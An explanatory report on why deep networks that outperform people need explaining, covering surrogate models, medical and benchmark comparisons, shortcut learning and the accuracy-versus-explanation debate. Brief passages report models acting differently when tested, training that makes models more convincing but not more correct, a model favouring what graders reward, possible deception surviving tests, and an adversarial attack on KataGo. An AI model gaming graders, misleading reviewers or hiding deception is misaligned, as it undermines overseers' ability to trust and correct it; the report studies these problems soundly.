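# Why networks that outperform people need explaining, and how classical models are used to explain them

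## What does it mean to explain a deep network, and where do such networks outperform people?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that develops methods for showing people why a computer model produced a particular output. Most of its work today concerns deep networks, which compute their output through many layers of learned numerical weights. Deep networks label medical scans, play Go and write the replies of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some older systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, applied hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. A deep network has no such rules to list, so researchers often explain it with the help of classical models, which are model types from statistics or earlier machine learning. People can read some of these models directly.

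### How a network gets from input to output

A deep network works on numbers, so the first step turns the input into numbers: the brightness of each pixel in an image, the blood values in a patient's record, a code for each word or word fragment in a text. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative sums with zero. The results go to the second layer, which does the same with different weights, and so on until the last layer gives the output, such as the probability that a scan shows a tumour. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

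$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the list of numbers from the layer before, $W_l$ holds the weights, $b_l$ holds constants that the layer adds, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a great many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in whatever direction shrinks the error.

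Anyone who has all of a network's weights can repeat its calculation and get the same output, but this falls short of explaining the output. A very small network shows why. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two middle units. One unit computes $a - b$ and the other computes $b - a$. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs their sum. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the output is 2, and raising $a$ raises it. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5, the output is again 2, but raising $a$ lowers it. The effect of $a$ depends on $b$, so it can't be read from any weight, since the weights are the same in both cases.

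In this example a person can still work out that the network computes the distance between two numbers. But with $n$ such units, there can be up to $2^n$ combinations of units at zero and units above zero, each with its own formula, and large language models have billions of weights. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this nesting of non-linear steps makes deep networks opaque because it hides what information in the input led to the decision.

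### The classical models

Four classical models appear often in work on explanation. Suppose each predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The model's inputs, such as age or a blood value, are called features. A feature can also be a word, a patch of an image, or a group of inputs that the analyst treats as one unit.

- A linear regression multiplies each feature by one number and adds up the results. If the number for age is 0.05, a person reads that ten more years of age add half a day, whatever the patient's other values.
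- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A person follows one path: over 70, poor kidney function, therefore nine days.
- An additive model adds up one curve per feature, $f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$. A person looks at the curve for age and sees that the expected stay is flat until 60 and then climbs.
- Boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left over. A person reads a summary, for instance that questions about age removed more error than questions about any other feature.

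In their basic forms, linear regression and the additive model leave out interactions, in which the combined effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, neither model can represent an effect of age that occurs only in patients with poor kidney function, but a decision tree can.

Some classical models, such as boosted trees, are not readable. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, which depends on the model's size as well as its type. A person can follow a tree with five questions, but not a tree with five thousand or a linear regression on ten thousand features.

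### What counts as an explanation

An interpretable model's calculation serves as its explanation. For deep networks, people mostly rely on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the network, it can be wrong about how the network behaves.

An explanation of a deep network may concern one prediction or the network's overall behaviour. Samek and colleagues give an example of explaining one prediction, using a photograph that a network correctly labelled "rooster". Their method scored each pixel by how much it contributed to that label, and the high scores fell on the bird's red comb and wattle. These scores don't show whether the network relies on combs in general, or how it would label a rooster whose head is out of view. An explanation of the network's overall behaviour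 would have to answer those questions, but it would usually give less detail about any single case.

Two tools recur in both kinds of work. The first is the surrogate model, a simpler model trained to reproduce the outputs of another. A global surrogate covers all inputs, while a local one covers a single case and its variations. The second is feature importance, a number that measures how much a feature matters to a model's output or accuracy under a stated definition. Many importance methods use masking, which means removing or replacing some features and recording how the output changes. The Shapley value, a widely used importance score, is a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added.

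The quality of a post-hoc explanation depends on two properties that people easily confuse, fidelity and faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. If a tree and a network give the same answer in 95 of 100 cases, the tree's fidelity on those cases is 95%. Fidelity does not measure whether the answers are correct, so a tree that copies the network's mistakes has higher fidelity than one that corrects them. Faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies what the network actually uses.

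High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, a bank's network might decide on loans by income in a city where people with low incomes mostly live in certain districts. A decision tree that uses only the district might match nearly all the network's decisions and still identify the wrong feature. Changing the district in an application but not the income would reveal the error, because the tree's decision would change and the network's would not. The problem is practical, since Samek and colleagues cite experiments in which models classified equally well while relying on largely different features. Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean what this report calls fidelity, so a reported score needs a definition.

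### Where networks are ahead

In this report, a network outperforms people when it scores higher than skilled humans on a stated task and measure. Such a result does not show how the network compares with people on other tasks, and its significance depends on who the humans were and what help they had.

Some of the earliest clear cases of networks outperforming people came from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, and networks beat professionals at Texas hold'em poker soon afterwards. Games allow unusually clean comparisons because both sides play by the same rules and the result shows which side won. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which astonished expert observers, is a famous example of the opacity described above. According to Samek and colleagues, it was unclear during the match why the system had played the move, although it turned out to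 decide the game.

The usual test of scientific knowledge is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged flawed. It reports a score of 34% for skilled people from other fields, who had free use of the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 reached 39% in 2023. As of 1 September, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), which lists the testing company's own runs, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, with two competitors within a point of it.

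The 95% and the 65% come from different sets of questions, however. Vals AI used the Diamond subset, 198 questions that the makers kept because both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. This rule removes questions that experts got wrong, so a new group of experts might well score above 65% on the rest. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares a model score of about 94% with the same 65%, but concedes that the comparison is "not perfectly clean". The models' scores look more reliable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer reported 86.4% on Diamond and the research institute Epoch AI measured 84.8% in its independent runs, a difference smaller than the standard error of 2.6 points. The networks probably do outperform experts on these questions, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

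The best-documented medical comparison of 2026 is in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), which tested a language-model agent called MIRA inside a sealed-off copy of an electronic record system. MIRA questioned a simulated patient by chat, ordered tests, read the results and named a diagnosis. The simulated patient was another AI agent that answered only from the history in a real patient's file. Physicians worked through the same 311 cases under the same conditions. Microsoft has reported similar comparisons with its own system, MAI-DxO, in a 2025 preprint and an October 2026 paper in *Science*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the preprint, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives figures from the *Science* paper.

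| Cases | System's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy | Who the physicians were | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 emergency cases, eight diseases | 87.8% | 78.1% | Four board-certified physicians | Ferber and colleagues |
| The same 311 cases | 87.8% | 71.1% | Four residents and two board-certified physicians | Ferber and colleagues |
| 304 published case conferences (2025) | 80–85.5% | 20% | 21 generalists without search engines or colleagues | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* |
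| 304 published case conferences (2026) | 83.2% | 36.1% | Generalists with reference materials | IBTimes UK |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | Practising physicians with reference materials | IBTimes UK |

The physicians' column varies far more than the system's. On the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, which lean towards extreme diagnoses, physicians scored 16 points higher in the study that let them look things up. A lead of sixty points over generalists without references is therefore weaker evidence than MIRA's lead of ten over specialists who had everything MIRA had. Even that lead varied by disease. MIRA scored 95.2% on pancreatitis against 78.6% for the board-certified physicians, but the two were level on pancreatic cancer. Both did comparatively badly on pneumonia and urinary tract infections.

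Both teams tested systems they had built. A group at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a model made by OpenAI, partly on real cases from the hospital's emergency department. The group found that the model matched and often outperformed doctors, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports. The emergency cases in the table come from the research database MIMIC-IV and its emergency-department companion, which hold records from the same hospital. Three results therefore rest largely on one hospital's patients, and Ferber and colleagues call for studies in live care.

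For many medical tasks, nobody has compared networks with people. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* reviewed 71 studies and found that only eight directly compared AI with physicians. In practice, a physician would more often work with such a system than compete with it, and could follow it when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance).

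Two results from the last weeks of 2026 add to the list, but the evidence for them is weaker. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared quarterly earnings forecasts from a company called Samaya with analysts' estimates, and Samaya won 40 times out of 50. Companies tend to report slightly more than analysts predict, though, so simply raising every analyst estimate a little would also win many of these comparisons. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The model started from working programs and had up to 12 hours to improve them, so the result is more about improving code than writing it from scratch. The source is a brief news item, so this result deserves less weight than the medical studies.

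### Where people lead or the comparison is open

Whole pieces of professional work are harder to score than exam questions. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each ending in a deliverable such as a report. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the best model of 2025 equalled or beat the human expert in just under half of the tasks, and that the graders agreed with one another only to a limited degree. The experts' lead was narrow and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the result is weak evidence about how models and experts compare at the end of 2026.

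*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) more recently tested models on tasks from chip design, law, quantitative trading and other well-paid fields, and the best model scored much lower, at 12%. This score shows that the tasks are hard for networks, but it would show that people do better only if skilled people scored higher on the same tasks.

People may still be better than networks at working out what a task is. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi agreed that it solves extremely hard problems, but found that it was poor at understanding what the user wanted and tended to produce whatever an automated grader would score highly. Zvi relied on users' impressions and did not compare the model with people,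 and in the quoted passage Brown does not say which domains or people he means.

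## Why does a network that outperforms people need more explanation, not less?

People usually check a computer system by doing its task themselves and comparing answers. If a physician diagnoses better than a program does, a difference between their answers usually means that the program is wrong. As the program improves, a difference proves less and less. The argument for explaining networks that outperform people starts from this problem:

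1. People can check a system that is weaker than they are by redoing its task.
2. They can't check a stronger system this way, because most differences between its answers and theirs come from their own mistakes.
3. Test scores can show that the system is stronger, but only under the conditions of the test.
4. So people who want to rely on the system beyond those conditions need some access to the reasons behind its answers.

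The last step is the most open to dispute. Even if the earlier steps hold, people might need only broader tests or, on a rival view, a good enough record of accuracy.

### How researchers have put the case

Samek and colleagues gave four reasons for explanation in 2017: verification, improvement, learning and compliance with the law. Verification means that an expert examines what a system relies on before anyone trusts it. They consider this essential in medicine and self-driving cars, where a single wrong prediction can do serious harm. Improvement means that developers who can see what a model relies on can more easily find its weaknesses and the biases in its training data. Learning means that people pick up patterns they had missed but a network found in millions of examples. The legal reason is that someone has to answer for a wrong decision, and a person who is refused a loan by a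 bank's system may want to know why.

Explaining a network so that people can check its answers and learn from it becomes more pressing once it outperforms them. People have little to learn from a weak system, and they can check its answers by redoing its work. A refused loan applicant, however, has the same claim to reasons whether the bank's system is better or worse than its staff.

AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol illustrates both points. "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move," said Fan Hui, a professional player. An expert who could veto moves that looked wrong might well have vetoed this decisive one. Samek and colleagues also expected professionals to have adopted the new strategies that such systems found. They concede that AlphaGo's opacity did no harm. A Go match ends with a clear result and nobody suffers from a bad move, whereas a physician who followed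 an equally strange recommendation would risk a patient's health.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) applies the same argument to general-purpose systems such as chat assistants. Researchers can't reliably explain why these systems produce particular outputs, or offer the quantitative guarantees of reliability that older safety-critical industries often require. Tests don't make up for this, because models can find shortcuts to correct answers on multiple-choice questions, and some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In one study the report describes, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

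Bengio and colleagues are much less sure that explanation is the remedy. They write that methods for explaining a model's internal workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Developers have so far made little use of these methods in their products, and experts disagree about how promising they are.

Amodei (2025), who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the models work inside. Companies avoid using them in some high-stakes settings because they can't set firm limits on the models' behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. In some areas, such as mortgage lending, the law blocks their use because it requires decisions to be explained.

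Amodei adds a reason that is not on the 2017 list. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that a model is honest, because a model that training had made deceptive would behave well in them too. He compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He was describing a possible future problem, since at the time he knew of no solid evidence of such deception outside artificial experiments. He also has a commercial interest in explanation, because Anthropic hopes to sell its models to industries that value it. He has in mind methods for looking inside the network, which are mostly different from the classical models other researchers use.

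### What a disagreement reveals

Redoing the task is a less useful way to check a network when the network outperforms the person checking it. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, a network answers them with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent. The network is right and the person wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, while the person is right and the network wrong in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. They therefore disagree in 23% of cases, and the network is right in 19 out of 23 of these, or 83%. A person who overrode the network at every disagreement would lower the accuracy from 95% to 80%.

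Now suppose that the person sees an explanation with each of the network's answers and uses it to decide when to override. Among the disagreements, let $h$ be the share of the network's errors that the person overrides, and $a$ the share of its correct answers that the person overrides by mistake. The accuracy of the two together is

$$0.95 + 0.04h - 0.19a$$

The explanation helps only if $0.04h$ is larger than $0.19a$, so $h/a$ must exceed 4.75. The person must be almost five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold equals the network's odds of being right (95 to 5, or 19) divided by the person's odds (80 to 20, or 4), so it rises steeply as the network's accuracy approaches 100%. The table shows the threshold for networks of different accuracy, with the person's accuracy fixed at 80%.

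| Network's accuracy | Cases in which the two disagree | Network right when they disagree | $h/a$ must exceed | Most that overriding can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 0.375 | 32 points |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 1 | 16 points |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 4.75 | 4 points |
| 99% | 20.6% | 96% | 24.75 | 0.8 points |

A reviewer who overrides half of a network's errors and only 5% of its correct answers, a ratio of 10, raises the accuracy of the 95% network to about 96% but lowers that of the 99% network to about 98.4%. So as networks improve, people need explanations for more tasks, and those explanations must separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Experiments on reviewers would have to test whether real explanations reach such ratios.

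The last column of the table supports the other side of the argument. If a network really is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer can add less than one percentage point of accuracy, so it may be sensible to leave the network alone.

The assumption that errors are independent is often false. A blurred scan is hard for both a network and a radiologist, so their errors tend to fall on the same cases. Suppose both are wrong in 3% of cases, instead of the 1% that independence would give. The network alone is then right in 17% of cases and the person alone in 2%, so the threshold rises from 4.75 to 8.5. If the person is wrong whenever the network is, the network is right in every disagreement and any override does harm.

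Errors that the network and the person share also go unnoticed, because the two agree. When both are wrong in 3% of cases, three out of every five network errors are shared. An explanation could still expose some of them by showing that the network reached the shared answer for a bad reason, a benefit the formula leaves out. If the two never erred on the same case, for example because they relied on different evidence, every network error would cause a disagreement and the threshold would fall to 4.

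The person's accuracy may also change. The World Economic Forum's article on oversight warns that reviewers keep their skill through practice, which they lose when they hand the work to a network. If the person slipped from 80% to 70% and the network stayed at 95%, the threshold would rise to about 8.1. The worry is plausible, but the article has no measurements of lost skill. Its main illustration, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them, is hypothetical.

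These figures assume that we know the network's accuracy on the cases at hand. Suppose the 95% network moves to another hospital, where it is right only 70% of the time. The person is now right in 63% of disagreements. A reviewer who has learned to defer to the network will defer at the wrong times, and can't detect the drop in accuracy from the first hospital's score.

### Faults behind high scores

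*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the best-known examples, a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. Several institutions wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that predicts probabilities. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

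The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because it would have classed patients with asthma as low risk when their survival was due to intensive care.

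Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They inferred that the networks had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the pattern, then "certainly" the networks had as well, while Caruana (2017) uses "probably" in his slides. Retellings can omit the difference between what was observed and what was inferred. Samek and colleagues, for example, describe an AI system that learned the pattern, but don't mention that it was the readable models that showed it.

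The researchers knew how to remove the asthma problem from the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients. They still judged the networks too risky to use on patients, because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, which would have made them look safe to send home.

Later work made this worry more credible. Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few interactions to the records of 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the researchers of the 1990s had not noticed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the old network had also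 learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease.

An ordinary test could not have caught these patterns, because the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Using the asthma pattern therefore improved a model's score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model suits a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. A score that is a good guide for the insurer can therefore mislead the hospital.

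The pneumonia project is less direct evidence about explanation than its fame suggests. It compared networks with other models and did not measure how well doctors would have done. The warning came from a readable model trained on the same data, which revealed a misleading pattern in the data but did not show what the network had learned from it.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured a similar problem directly in chest X-rays. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

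Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each hospital separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A second network they trained to identify an image's source was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. Clues to the source include the small labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

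An experiment supports this account. The team assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on the two hospitals' images but not on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also did about as well on Indiana's images as on their own hospital's, so performance does not always drop on images from elsewhere.

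The pattern has appeared for other conditions, however. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 detection networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from another source. The loss also occurred when the training images all came from a single region, which the researchers had expected to be safer. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes networks that detect collapsed lungs and do worse on images without a chest drain. Because a drain treats a collapsed lung, a network that relies on it will do best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

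*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and undoubtedly better than people. The team trained an opponent purely on games against KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the team blocked this with a fixed rule and repeated the training, the new opponent exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring without KataGo detecting the danger.

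The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that beat any human, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the opponent played Go badly and lost to amateurs. Human experts could learn its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and Wang and colleagues note that such training tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find. It did not remove KataGo's weakness to the ring, although people handle such positions without difficulty.

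KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding ring positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the retrained program from December 2023. After the developer added more positions, another version won 56% against the program from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The repairs helped, since the first attack had won far more often. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle, which a person would learn from a good explanation of the mistake.

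Harder tests can reveal some of these weaknesses without explaining the network. Images from another hospital exposed the weakness of the X-ray networks, and a purpose-built opponent exposed KataGo's. For X-rays, a test at each new hospital is an obvious precaution. But a harder test helps only if someone thinks of the right condition to test and the test is possible. In the pneumonia project, a hospital would have had to withhold intensive care from asthma patients to find out how they fare without it. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, so the only safe way to find the problem was to look at what the models had learned.

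### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Another objection is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. If all tasks were like this, people could check a stronger system's answers without redoing its work or knowing how it reached them.

The objection holds best for mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A small, well-understood program can check every step, however the network found the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this is usually far easier than proving it.

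For computer code, the objection holds in part. If a program sorts a list, a few lines of code can confirm each time that the output is in order and nothing is missing. Many programs have no such simple check, so developers run them on test inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that passes may still fail on inputs that nobody included, and test scores for networks have the same limit.

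Much professional advice can't be checked quickly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure, kidney disease and a history of falls, whose doctor asks a model whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke but could cause internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor needs time and care to judge the model's answer. What happens to her afterwards won't show whether the advice was sound either, because her outcome depends partly on chance.

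Training can also make the check less reliable when the check is a person's impression. Developers often train language models to produce answers that human raters approve of. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which this training made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In the earlier calculation, reviewers of such a model would override fewer of its errors, even though it made just as many.

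## Is proven accuracy enough to deploy a network that nobody can explain?

People who can neither redo a network's work nor quickly check its answers can still count how often it turns out to be right. Several philosophers hold that a good enough record is sufficient reason to use a network that nobody can explain. A hospital, for example, may use one if careful tests have shown that it is reliable at its task. Some opponents reply that accurate networks don't always lead to good decisions. Others say that people are owed reasons even when the decisions are good.

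### The case for relying on accuracy

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew on this history to ask why AI should meet a standard that doctors often don't, as Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London argues that when nobody understands the underlying causes well, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients, because some diseases go undiagnosed and some people undergo needless tests.

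Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This harmful practice ended only after clinical trials compared patients' outcomes and showed that the theory was false.

The comparison with drugs supports deploying unexplained networks only if they go through similar tests. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions after trials that measure what happens to patients, whereas most of the network results described so far are scores on stored cases. A drug's mechanism, even if unknown, also tends to work much the same way in different hospitals, but the chest X-ray networks relied partly on clues that were useful only at the hospitals that had supplied the training images.

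Defenders of accuracy can accept all this. They respond to the pneumonia project by proposing to restrict each network to the exact decision for which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve drugs for specific uses. But someone first has to notice that the hospital's decision differs from the one tested, and in the pneumonia project, people needed a readable model to notice this.

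Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people are justified in believing an opaque system's result if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism. In their example, medical staff may trust the chemotherapy dose a program calculates because the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow how it reached that dose.

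On this account, a high test score is only part of reliability. Developers should also compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data, check that a result is not an artefact of how they built the model, and look at how earlier uses of such systems turned out. Experts also have to judge whether the system makes sense. Buijsman illustrates this condition with a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It could do well on a technical test and still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality.

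This condition still requires some explanation. An expert can reject the criminality score from its inputs alone. The chest X-ray networks, however, received sensible images but picked up clues about which hospital had taken them, and knowing the input would not have alerted a radiologist to that.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a network with a simpler model only moves the opacity, because users have no better grounds for trusting the simpler model than for trusting the network. This seems too quick, since a person can read a small decision tree from top to bottom and anyone can measure its fidelity. Their objection is stronger for faithfulness, which is much harder to establish.

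They conclude that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but not yet in acting on it, which is a more modest claim than their title suggests. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The doctors can't tell from the prediction who is right, so people still have to deliberate. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the paper's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They also discussed this difference between believing a result and acting on it.

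The theory also sets no threshold for how reliable a system must be. According to its formal version, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. That is surely true, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether 90% accuracy is enough.

Krishnan (2020) argues that the needs behind the usual calls for explanation can be met in other ways. A system's reliability gives users grounds for believing its output. People can detect discrimination by comparing the system's results across groups, and can correct a bias without knowing how the system works inside. When a doctor and a system disagree, Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system considered.

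The point about discrimination is convincing for patterns across thousands of decisions, but it helps a single applicant less, because she can't tell from group averages whether her own refusal was fair. Also, a list of the features a system considered is already a modest explanation. Buijsman doubts such a list would settle many disagreements, since experiments that showed people feature importance scores found little or no benefit.

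### The mammography trial

The best practical evidence for relying on accuracy comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, a network gave each mammogram in the trial's AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists but provided no reasons for marking them.

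Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

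| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at tumour stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which tends to grow slowly | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

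The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse than usual screening. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is within the 20% limit, so the trial met its criterion. But the range includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Gommers says in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study was not large enough to show superiority. The ICT&health headline *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) therefore claims more than the trial established.

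The gains in detection and workload are clearer. ICT&health cites earlier analyses of the trial in which radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers. The final sensitivity figures and interval cancer rates fit that increase in detection, since together they imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and about 262 in the other.

The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were assigned to the groups at random, so the AI group probably didn't have many more cancers to begin with. Without AI, most of the extra ones would presumably have been found later or never. Finding a dangerous cancer years earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. The published figures don't show how many there were of each kind, and they don't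 include deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI's main strength in the dispute about explanation is that it measured the results of the whole screening procedure, including the radiologists' part, whereas the medical comparisons described earlier mostly measured a system's answers. But MASAI had no group in which radiologists also received reasons, so it doesn't show that reasons would have added nothing. It also isn't evidence for letting the network decide by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

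### When an accurate system leads to worse decisions

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' view that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes work, a person usually reviews a system's output before the final decision, so the system's accuracy does not determine the accuracy of the decision. As the earlier calculation showed, a reviewer who too often overrides an accurate network makes the results worse. Buijsman cites experiments in which people with an accurate system did no better than people without one.

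He adds that decisions need correcting over time, which is harder without reasons. Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, she only needs to see her data to object. If the data are right but the network weighed them badly, she needs to know how it weighed them. One proposal would let people suggest a different rule and test it against the one the system follows. But nobody can say where the boundary between approval and refusal lies in an opaque network, so even if another rule gave her the loan, she could not show that it was better.

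Developers have a similar problem when they look for the cause of an error. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The cause of that error is easy to guess, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman expects explanations to allow more targeted repairs, although he admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little with a faulty network except train it further on other data. The repairs to KataGo were also limited to further training.

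The answer depends largely on whether available explanations deliver what Buijsman hopes for. He grants that in most experiments they have barely improved people's decisions. He thinks these explanations failed to give people any real understanding of the system, so the experiments are little evidence of how real understanding would affect decisions. He may be right, but a hospital that has to decide now can choose only among existing methods. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, more hopefully, that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

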